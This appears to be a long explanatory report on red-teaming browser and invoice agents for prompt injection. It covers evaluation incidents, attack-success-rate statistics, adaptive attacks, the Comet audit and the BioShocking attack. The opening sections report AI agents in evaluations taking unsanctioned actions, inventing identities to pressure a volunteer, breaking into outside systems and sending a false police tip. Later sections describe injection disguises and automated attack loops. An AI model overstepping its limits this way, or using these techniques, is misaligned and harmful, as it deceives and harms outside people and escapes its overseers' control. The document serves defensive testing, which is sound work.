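AISI had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI staff ended every run within about an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because the evaluation itself had no monitoring.

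Testing an invoice agent is less dangerous than these cases suggest, because the testers had told the models to attack something and had removed the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

A quieter incident is more relevant to browser agents. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions forbade logging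 in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with fewer cyber safeguards:

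- The environment has no internet access by default and can connect only to the model. The testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model itself tries to escape from the environment, under close human supervision.
- The testers confirm that the model can complete the task by permitted means.
- The prompt states what is in and out of scope, as an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" and not as a claim that there is no access.
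- A live monitor knows the scope and ends any run that goes outside it.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding live monitoring and finer network controls. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. OpenAI also lists network protections, regular security tests and a central incident team among its changes.

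Anthropic's rules don't bind ordinary customers, but a wholesaler can adopt most of them with little effort. Before each session, a tester can try to open an outside website from the agent's browser and confirm that the network blocks it. The testers should also run every scenario once without the attack, because an agent trying to finish its task may look for the real accounting system if the test one is down. For the same reason, the imaginary suppliers shouldn't share a name or web address with any real business.

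Written limits are worth including, but they don't contain an agent. When Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents, clues that an attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real made much difference to Mythos 5. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

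The monitor should rely more on the agent's actions than on its explanations. Anthropic found that one set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. For the wholesaler, a log of blocked web requests would be simpler than either and much harder for the agent to influence with its explanations.

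The agent also needs a permitted way to give up. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. The invoice agent's instructions should be to leave a bill for the clerk when something is wrong, and the test should count that as acceptable.

### The rules of engagement

The rules of engagement begin with the names of the people in charge and written permission from each system's owner. They also give the name and telephone number of someone who can stop the test at any hour, since a run of several hundred attempts may continue overnight.

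Testers then need their own accounts. AWS recommends credentials created only for the test, kept in a secure store and replaced after each assessment, because a shared or long-lived password can end up in a log or in the final report. All the data in those accounts should be invented. Copying last month's real invoices would expose suppliers' bank details to the testers and in every screenshot they keep, though it would save a day's work.

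The test agent should not share memory with the agent that staff use. Otherwise a planted instruction could outlast the test and influence real work. Testers should also clear the chat, the mailbox and the draft bills between attempts. At AISI, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so runs that should have been independent were not.

The network allows connections only to the systems in the test and the vendor's own servers, and records everything it blocks. The company should keep these records in its own account, as AWS advises, and read them after the test to confirm that nobody went out of scope. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own history. Hanstock warns that someone may later have to reconstruct an agent's work from logs that the agent produced.

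Stop conditions have to be specific enough for software to enforce. A human tester who sees something odd will usually pause, but an agent needs a coded rule, such as "stop if a request reaches an address that is not on the list". "Stop if anything unexpected happens" is too vague because it doesn't specify what the software should detect.

Someone needs to be responsible for clean-up, with a deadline for deleting the test accounts and drafts, replacing the credentials and checking that no planted email has reached the real mailbox. If the test has touched an outside system, the company should tell that system's owner promptly. AISI had to work with GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove what its agents had left there and warn the users the agents had contacted.

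The rules should also settle who reports a flaw in the vendor's product, and when anyone may publish it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, but three of the other vendors hadn't replied when they wrote the paper. A company should plan to protect itself until the vendor responds, for example by switching off the affected feature.

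### How a narrow scope gives false comfort

Suppose the wholesaler hires a firm that offers a tempting fixed price. The firm sends 500 stock injection texts to the model, once each, and counts a success only if the reply contains private data. It reports no successes.

Each of those choices is defensible, but together they leave out nearly everything the wholesaler fears. The test had no accounting system in which to create a false bill. The testers used stock texts without adapting them to the model, and trying each text only once would miss most of the attacks that work occasionally. The test also left out forged invoices, the biggest threat on the company's list, because they contain no planted instruction. The finance director, who sees only the result of zero, might approve the agent for the whole company.

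The laboratories' own reviews had gaps of this kind. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed the records of a set of tests that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

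A company can't test every threat, so it should list the ones it left out, and why, beside the test results. Otherwise, the risk owner may mistake an untested threat for one that the agent resisted.

### The invoice test on one page

The wholesaler's 50 scenarios follow its threat model. Thirty contain planted instructions, and these combine five attacker goals, three places where the instructions appear (the email, an attached PDF and a scanned image) and two kinds of sender (a known supplier and a stranger). Twelve are genuine invoices with an irregularity, such as a missing purchase order number. The other eight are forged invoices without planted instructions.

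The agent will probably copy most of the forgeries accurately, so testing the clerk is more useful. The company tells the clerk to expect checks but not when. It then mixes eight drafts, one from each forgery, with 72 genuine-looking ones and counts how many of the eight the clerk catches.

| Item | What the company and testers agree |
|---|---|
| Target | The invoice agent in its separate browser profile, with the version, model and settings that staff will use |
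| Attacker | Can email the invoice address at will, and knows the product, the agent's instructions and the accounting screens |
| Settings to check first | The login can't send payments or change bank details, the mailbox can't send, only two sites open, memory is off and the profile has no other extensions |
| Main test | 50 scenarios with 10 attempts each, or 500 attempts, after three days for refining the attacks |
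| Attacker's goals | Change the amount or supplier on a bill, alter another supplier's draft, add a false note of approval, send invoice data out, or open a site that is not on the list |
| Safeguards | All on. The six data-theft scenarios then run again with the testers' server on the allowlist, and the results stay separate |
| Environment | A test mailbox and a staging accounting system, with invented suppliers and a reset after every attempt |
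| Success for the attacker | A saved draft that differs from the answer sheet in the way the attacker intended, a seeded account number in the log of the testers' server, or a page opened on a site that is not on the list |
| Also recorded | Harmful actions that a safeguard blocked, honest bills entered wrongly or not at all, invented details, and forgeries the clerk misses |
| Exclusions | The live accounting system and mailbox, suppliers' websites, the vendor's servers beyond normal use, attempts to overload any system, and staff's personal accounts |
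| Immediate stop | A request reaches an address that is not on the list, a real person outside the test receives a message, real data appears in the test, or logging fails |
| Pause | The vendor updates the product, or the agent fails an ordinary task five times in a row |
| After a stop | Disconnect the agent, keep the logs, and telephone the finance director within 30 minutes |
| Clean-up | Delete test accounts and drafts and replace credentials within two working days |
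| Not tested | A malicious extension, a break-in at the vendor, and false details in memory (which is off) |
| Written authority | The finance director for the company's own systems, with written permission from the agent's vendor, the mail provider and the accounting software's maker wherever their terms require it |

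## Reading attack success rates

Suppose the wholesaler's testers make their 500 attempts and ten succeed. Very different weaknesses could produce this 2% attack success rate. All ten successes might come from one scenario, such as a scanned invoice from a stranger, which would mean the agent has a single weakness that attackers can exploit every time. Or they might come from ten scenarios with one success each, which would mean it has many weaknesses that attackers can rarely exploit. The company could avoid the first problem by sending all scanned invoices to the clerk, but the ten occasional failures would be much harder to deal with.

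Published rates are ambiguous in the same way. They also depend on who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attacker had and which safeguards were on, so when a buyer compares two products by their headline percentages, the difference may come from the tests rather than the products.

### Three ways to count

Developers mostly report one of three rates:

- The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts. It estimates how often a single hostile page or email would work.
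- The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It estimates how much of the test a persistent attacker could get through.
- The rate within k attempts is the chance of at least one success in k tries, where k might be 1, 10 or 15. With one try it is the same as the rate per attempt, and it can only rise from there.

An attack success rate can rise sharply with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. All three figures are correct, but a salesperson would quote the lowest and a critic the highest.

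The success rate per scenario also depends on the number of attempts, even if that number isn't reported. The first ten attempts at a scenario may fail and the fiftieth succeed, so a buyer can't compare the rate from a test that allowed ten attempts with the rate from one that allowed 200.

Tests also differ in what they count as an attempt. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic counted only attacks that each model encountered. If a test also counts runs in which the agent never opened the hostile page, its attack success rate will be lower even though the agent is no safer.

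### The browser results for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives browser results both per attempt and per scenario. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, wrote the attacks. Each of the 129 scenarios had a planted instruction where the model was certain to see it, in a screenshot or in the text of a page. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario, 1,290 in all, and a program checked whether the attack had worked.

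The table gives the results with safeguards off and "thinking" on, meaning the model reasons at length before it acts. The last column is calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Scenarios expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) | 126 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 (55%) | 125 |
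| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (8.5%) | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 (7.0%) | 12 |

The last column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of the scenario or earlier attempts. For Opus 5, that chance is 3.70%, so the probability of ten failures in a row would be 0.963^10, or about 0.69. At least one attempt would therefore succeed in about 31% of scenarios, or about 41 of them, compared with the 11 observed.

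The successes therefore cluster in a few scenarios. About 48 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 scenarios, where an average of more than four in ten attempts worked. All 1,180 attempts in the other 118 scenarios failed. The average of 3.70% describes almost none of the scenarios. An attacker would have a good chance of succeeding within two tries in one of the 11 weak scenarios, but might make many attempts without success in any of the others.

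Older results have the same pattern. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be over 99%, but the published figure was 63%. Calculating the rate for many attempts from the rate for one is therefore unsafe. It usually exaggerates the danger in most scenarios and hides how vulnerable the few weak ones are.

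Clustering also affects comparisons between models. Opus 5 looks four times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 when results are counted by attempt, but the two are hard to tell apart when results are counted by scenario. By scenario, the Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a range around a measured share, runs from 4.8% to 14.6% for Opus 5 and from 3.7% to 12.7% for Sonnet 5.

Which rate to use depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. The rate per attempt is more relevant when the attacker runs a website that a company's agent may visit only once. A fraudster can keep emailing the invoice address, so the wholesaler should give more weight to the rate per scenario.

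Turning thinking on also changed the attack success rate, raising it from 17.8% to 31.5% of attempts for Opus 4.8 but lowering it slightly for Opus 5, from 4.30% to 3.70%.

### What a result of zero can show

Anthropic also ran the 129 scenarios with auto mode, which checks both what the agent reads and what it does. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that result.

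Much of this result is probably due to auto mode rather than to Opus 5. Mythos 5, which failed on 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, also had no failures with auto mode on. Opus 4.8 went from 31.5% to 0.08%, which is one successful attack in 1,290 attempts. The zero rate doesn't apply to an organisation that uses Opus 5 without auto mode. The 3.70% rate doesn't apply either, because Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always scans incoming content for planted instructions. The table doesn't give a rate for scanning without auto mode.

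A zero also doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. A simple calculation known as the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with it:

1. Let p be the true chance that an attack succeeds. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, by setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A larger p would make the observed result even less likely.
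3. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

This value is called a 95% upper bound. For 1,290 attempts it is 3/1,290, or 0.23%. For 129 scenarios it is 3/129, or 2.3%.

The 0.23% is a bound on the share of attempts that succeed, and it assumes that all 1,290 attempts were independent. That is hard to believe, because without safeguards, ten attempts on the same scenario tended to succeed or fail together. The 2.3% is a bound on the share of scenarios that would break within ten attempts, and it only requires the scenarios to be independent of each other. It is the better figure for someone worried about an attack that the testers didn't think of. Up to about one such scenario in 43 could work, which is a very good result but far from a solution.

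A bound on the attack success rate applies only to attacks like those in the test, because the calculation assumes that tested and future attacks are drawn at random from the same pool. Anthropic's 129 scenarios all involve instructions planted in content that the agent reads, so the results don't measure the risk from a malicious extension that takes over the agent, a button that moves before the click, or a forged invoice with no instructions in it. A larger n would tighten the bound, but the bound still wouldn't cover these attacks.

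### Zeros in the invoice test

If none of the wholesaler's 500 attempts succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% of attempts and 6% of scenarios. Even 6% is too optimistic, because the 50 scenarios cover different threats and only 30 contain planted instructions. For those 30, the bounds are 1% of attempts and 10% of scenarios. They also share goals, hiding places and senders, so they provide less evidence than 30 unrelated attacks would.

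Smaller groups of scenarios give even weaker evidence. Only six scenarios involve data theft, which is too few for the approximation in step 4 to be accurate. Solving the equation in step 2 exactly gives an upper bound of 39%. A finance director who reads "no data theft in 60 attempts" will probably assume a much lower figure.

The forged invoice is the top threat on the company's list, but it is tested least. If the clerk catches all eight forged drafts, the clerk's true miss rate could still be as high as 31%. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the clerk would need to catch about 60 forgeries without a miss. The company could spread them over several months, which would also keep the clerk alert.

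More scenarios would help with planted instructions too. Lowering the bound to 1% of scenarios takes 300 of them, and at ten attempts each and three minutes per attempt, the test would run for 150 hours. The scenarios would have to be different attacks, because changing the supplier's name on the same 30 invoices would increase n without testing anything new.

If an attack succeeds in one of the 50 scenarios, the measured success rate is 2%, with a Wilson interval of about 0.4% to 10.5%. The company should spend more time examining the working attack than interpreting that percentage.

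These rates apply only to hostile invoices. Most of the company's suppliers aren't attacking it, so a 0.6% success rate doesn't mean that six in every thousand bills will be false. But an attacker who sends a hundred hostile invoices, each with an independent 0.6% chance of success, would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one through.

### Attackers who adapt

Static tests replay fixed attacks, so they can understate how often an attacker who adapts along the way would succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

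The automated attacks all work as a loop. A program proposes some attacks, scores how close each one came to succeeding, keeps the most promising, and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand.

Two of the defences rely on wording. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a standard set of fixed attacks, success rates were as low as 1%, but the adaptive search raised them above 95% for both defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The team also attacked four detectors, which are separate models that scan text for attacks. The attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.

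One defence runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the two runs. Keeping this defence secret helped a little, as the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about it and 95% when they did.

On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers 100%. The human figure counts a case as broken if anyone in the contest broke it, across a very large number of attempts, so a typical person may not do better than the software. The gap still shows that testing with software alone can miss attacks that people find.

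These results come from the strongest attacker the team could build, which had plenty of computing power and could often see the detector's confidence score. A fraudster who emails small wholesalers is unlikely to have either advantage. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But they argue that a low success rate on a static test can't show how a defence would perform against a more capable attacker, and that failing to break a defence in an evaluation doesn't prove it sound.

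Newer models are still vulnerable to strong attackers. Gray Swan, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, makes an automated attacker called Shade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that an older version of Shade succeeded on 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded on 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. When Anthropic's scans of incoming content were turned on, the rate fell to 18.21%, but the stronger version still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

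The 90.93% attack success rate comes from a coding test, so it is not a rate for browser agents. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker, Shade, on the same scenarios used in the test, which few real attackers can do. Anthropic calls it a stress test. Still, both runs used the same model, Opus 5, and only the attacker had improved.

In July Anthropic described its browser test as adaptive. In September it explained, in the same card, that attackers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and that Anthropic had then applied them to the newer models. It describes no attempt to adapt them to auto mode. The zero success rates in the browser test therefore show that auto mode stops good attacks written for a different target. The test didn't measure how often a skilled attacker who spent a week studying auto mode would succeed, and the coding results are a reason not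 to assume that rate would be low.

### How much Opus 5's rate depends on the test

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic published nine rates for Opus 5 with thinking on and without its special safeguards against prompt injection.

| Test | Published | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, or rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | July | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
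| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | September | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
| Browser, 10 attempts each | July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, 10 attempts each | September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |
| Desktop control, 200 attempts each | July | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Desktop control, 200 attempts each | September | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, older Shade, 200 attempts each | July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, older Shade, 200 attempts each | September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
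| Coding, stronger Shade, 200 attempts each | September | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

The Gray Swan benchmark is a set of attacks that people wrote in public competitions and that worked on several models. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although Anthropic had not announced any change to the model. Between the two results, the benchmark grew from 1,130 attacks to 1,804 and added nine scenarios. Anthropic also began requiring outside testers to leave on the classifiers that block dangerous requests, such as help with hacking. When one of those classifiers flags a request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead.

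The published figures don't separate the two causes, but the larger set is the more likely cause. Anthropic did separate them for Fable 5.1, and the older model did no worse than the new one, with one successful attack in 1,653 runs compared with four in 5,471.

In the coding test, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's attack success rate with the older Shade was 9.26%, but it had no failures among the 369 requests it answered itself, so the 9.26% is close to being a rate for Opus 4.8.

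The browser tests showed a similar pattern. Of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded. Opus 4.8 had taken over in only 11% of attempts, but 20 of the successful attacks were on it. Attacks therefore succeeded about one time in six when Opus 4.8 answered and less than one time in a hundred when Fable 5.1 did. Entering invoices is unlikely to trigger a classifier that detects hacking, but a planted instruction might. The wholesaler should ask which model takes over when the classifier is triggered, and include that model in the threat model too.

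Mistakes in testing can also change a rate. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" for the newest Claude models had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. In the desktop-control test, the figure for Opus 5 without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, after the setting was corrected. Anthropic published the correction, and a company that had chosen its settings from the July table would have had good reason to review them.

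The rates also count every success equally. Anthropic checked the browser successes in September by hand and judged all of them to be in low-severity scenarios. A company that fears a particular outcome, such as a false bill, needs to know whether any of the scenarios resembled it.

### The competition behind the benchmark

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of the competitions that supplied the attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes co-wrote the paper, so the competition was independent of any one developer but not of the industry.

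Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%, or 17 times as high. The gap is much narrower by scenario, as participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted and Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%). Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The low percentages partly reflect how the organisers counted. A participant could try an attack, read the agent's reply, and submit the attempt for judging only if it looked promising. The published rates divide successes by all tries, including those never submitted. Across all models, the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of tries but 12.8% of submissions.

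The definition of success was also strict. In most scenarios the agent had to do the harmful thing and then hide it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action on about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the conditions in only about half of those cases, so its success rate was 8.5%. Concealment is worth measuring because a user who gets a normal-looking summary has no reason to check. But a bill is still false if the agent mentions it, so the wholesaler's own test rightly counts the saved draft whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

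In eight of the scenarios, agents used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard to operate simple websites such as booking systems, which makes these scenarios the closest to browser agents. The attack success rate in them was 3.13%, with a 95% interval of 2.96% to 3.31%. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts, but since they covered only eight scenarios, it gives little evidence of the success rate in any other scenario.

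Other features of the competition pushed the rates up. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to guess at both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

The team then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on a weak model can therefore make a strong one look immune. If the wholesaler's testers saved money by spending their three days of refinement on a cheaper model and used the real agent only for the final attempts, they would probably get a reassuringly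 low success rate and learn little about the agent's security.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the weakest model in the competition, but in the replay its attack success rate was 45%, lower than those of two other models. Many attacks that had beaten a model failed when the team retried them on that same model, so a single failed replay is poor evidence that a weakness is gone.

### Newer models and other developers

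Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rates of any model tested on the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, at 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Nearly all of its failures came in scenarios that involve controlling a screen, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate was 0.3% for coding and zero for agents that use tools without a screen. The 4.1% figure is therefore more relevant than the overall 1.0% to a browser agent that works from screenshots.

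In the September browser test, attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards succeeded on 2.64% of attempts and in 10 of 110 scenarios. None succeeded with auto mode on, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.7% of scenarios. This is slightly higher than the July bound because the September test had fewer scenarios. One attack succeeded against the earlier Fable 5 with auto mode on, after Opus 4.8 had taken over.

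The September rates no longer describe Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Neither comparison with Opus 5 gives a rate, so a buyer should look for the browser table before relying on either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

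Models from other companies did worse on the same benchmark. In July the best of them, Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%, and the other two GPT-5.6 models had 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Fifteen independent attempts at 3.1% would have given about 38% rather than 20.0%, so successes were clustered here as well. By September the best rival was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

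Anthropic chose to publish these comparisons, and they favour Anthropic, but Gray Swan ran the September tests and the gaps are too large to be due to chance. Comparisons could be unfair if they include models that took part in the competition that produced the attacks, because competitors tailor attacks to the models they are attacking, and those models then tend to do worse. In September Anthropic reported only on models that had not taken part. The other companies' models may have had extra safeguards running, which would have made them look better.

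Few other developers publish enough for a buyer to check. The technology news site VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents in mid-2026. Anthropic had tested prompt injection in four settings, including the browser. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score from one test, which used known attacks on connections to outside services. Meta had a benchmark of 97 agent tasks. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Buyers can't compare products without published rates, but a missing rate doesn't show that a product is weak.

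Attack success rates also vary between settings, which is another reason to want more than one score. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model controlled a screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. A company that had seen only the coding result would have underestimated the risk of letting the model control a screen.

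Attack success rates from outside testing can also mislead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan inserted attacks written by Shade into 85 recorded agent tasks and replayed them on a new model called Beam. The report warns that Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. Another company's model may resist such attacks only because they weren't developed against it, so a lower rate for Beam than for Claude wouldn't show that Beam is safer. Replaying a task recorded with a different model can also make the new model behave oddly.

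SOPBench comes closest to an independent comparison of commercial browsers. Its high leak rates for Atlas and Comet are hard to compare with Anthropic's zeros because its tests used different attacks, different goals and older models. SOPBench also reused the same few kinds of page, so its 150 runs on each browser provide much less evidence than 150 independent trials would.

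## Reporting findings, fixing them and testing again

To fix a weakness, a company needs to know what the agent did, on which set-up, and which safeguard should have stopped it. An attack success rate doesn't include these details, and few reports containing them become public. The fullest public account of a browser agent's testing before launch is Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*. The firm published it in February 2026 and had done the work for Perplexity in April 2025.

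### The audit of Comet

Trail of Bits began with a threat model that had two main trust zones. The user's computer held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers held the chat and agent sessions. The testers then looked for tools that moved data between the two zones, and found that Comet's assistant could fetch web pages, control the browser and search the browsing history.

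All the attacks were meant to steal the user's email. In each one, the user asks the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controls, and the contents of the user's Gmail end up on the attacker's server. The team built five working attacks from four techniques, which it calls summarization instructions, fake security mechanisms, fake system instructions and fake user request. Having a single goal makes success easy to check, because testers only need to see whether the email reached the server. But these attacks don't show whether the agent would also have sent a message or bought something.

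One attack worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelled some words. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the text as fraudulent. Testers should therefore save the exact text of every attack, and should treat the failure of a slightly different version as only weak evidence that the agent is secure.

The firm drew five recommendations from the audit:

- Model the threats from the start of development, including the trust boundaries and the data that crosses them.
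- Keep the developer's instructions, the user's requests and outside content at separate levels of trust.
- Attack the system regularly, using a library of injection techniques.
- Give the agent only the permissions its job needs, and check what it can actually reach.
- Validate, clean and monitor what goes into the model, as for any other untrusted input.

The public account omits much of what a buyer would want to know, including the hours spent, the model version, any severity ratings, and which fix addressed which attack. It also omits the number of attempts, so readers can't tell an attack that worked once from one that worked every time. Perplexity's head of security, Kyle Polley, is quoted as saying that the firm's approach helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch", but the account includes no retest results.

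### Comet after the audit

Other researchers soon found similar weaknesses. Brave's Reddit attack on Comet followed in August 2025. Willison (2025) noted in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet was passing part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions, which the audit's second recommendation warns against. In October, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reported that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. Perplexity's earlier repairs clearly didn't end the problem, though they may have fixed exactly what the auditors found.

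Perplexity published a broader, layered defence in November 2025 in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025). The harness treats every tool's output as untrusted and cleans up the raw page. A detector then checks for planted instructions before the agent's model reads the page, and the harness intervenes if the detector finds any.

To train and test the detector, the team built 14,719 sample pages. Many contained harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, because these are common on real pages. The average accuracy of more than 20 detectors fell from about 90% on pages with no such features to about 81% on pages with three. The detectors were also much better at finding instructions hidden in a page's code than at finding ones written into a visible paragraph.

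Perplexity's detector had an F1 score of 90.4%, a figure that combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Perplexity's dataset page, *BrowseSafe-Bench*, reports that about 98% of the detector's alarms were correct, but that it caught only 84% of attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reported that researchers at Lasso, a security firm, got past the detector 36% of the time, within hours and with standard techniques. That rate is for the detector alone, not for Comet, which has other layers of defence.

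The follow-up, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), collected 32,187 planted instructions that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites over the previous year or so. This is the strongest public evidence that such instructions are now common on the web, although it doesn't show how many users they harmed. When replayed word for word against seven models, the instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, and on 95.41% against Kimi K2.

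### BioShocking

In June 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, published the BioShocking attack. Its researchers built a page that led agents to act as if they were playing a game in which the normal rules didn't apply. They tested it on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. All six copied login credentials from the user's work account on a code-sharing site and gave them to the attacker. In the test, a harmless text file stood in for the credentials, and the attack required the user to ask the agent to play.

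The attack disguised as a game followed the same route as the attacks in the Comet audit, which used four other disguises. In each one, the agent went from a hostile page to a site where the user was signed in, copied something private and sent it to the attacker. If Perplexity had only taught Comet to recognise those four disguises, an attack with a different one would still have worked.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. Perplexity received its report in October 2025 and closed it without acting on it. Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never responded. Anthropic received its report in January 2026 and tried a patch, which failed. Mascellino contacted the vendors but quoted none of them, so their reasons are unknown. Perplexity may have thought the attack needed too much help from the user, or that its existing work on BrowseSafe already covered it.

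LayerX doesn't report which product versions it tested or how many times it tried the attack, so a customer can't tell how reliably the attack worked or whether it still works on their version. The failed patch is a good reason for customers to ask who retested a vendor's fix. The people who found the flaw are well placed to retest it, because they know which variations they tried.

### Writing up a finding that works only some of the time

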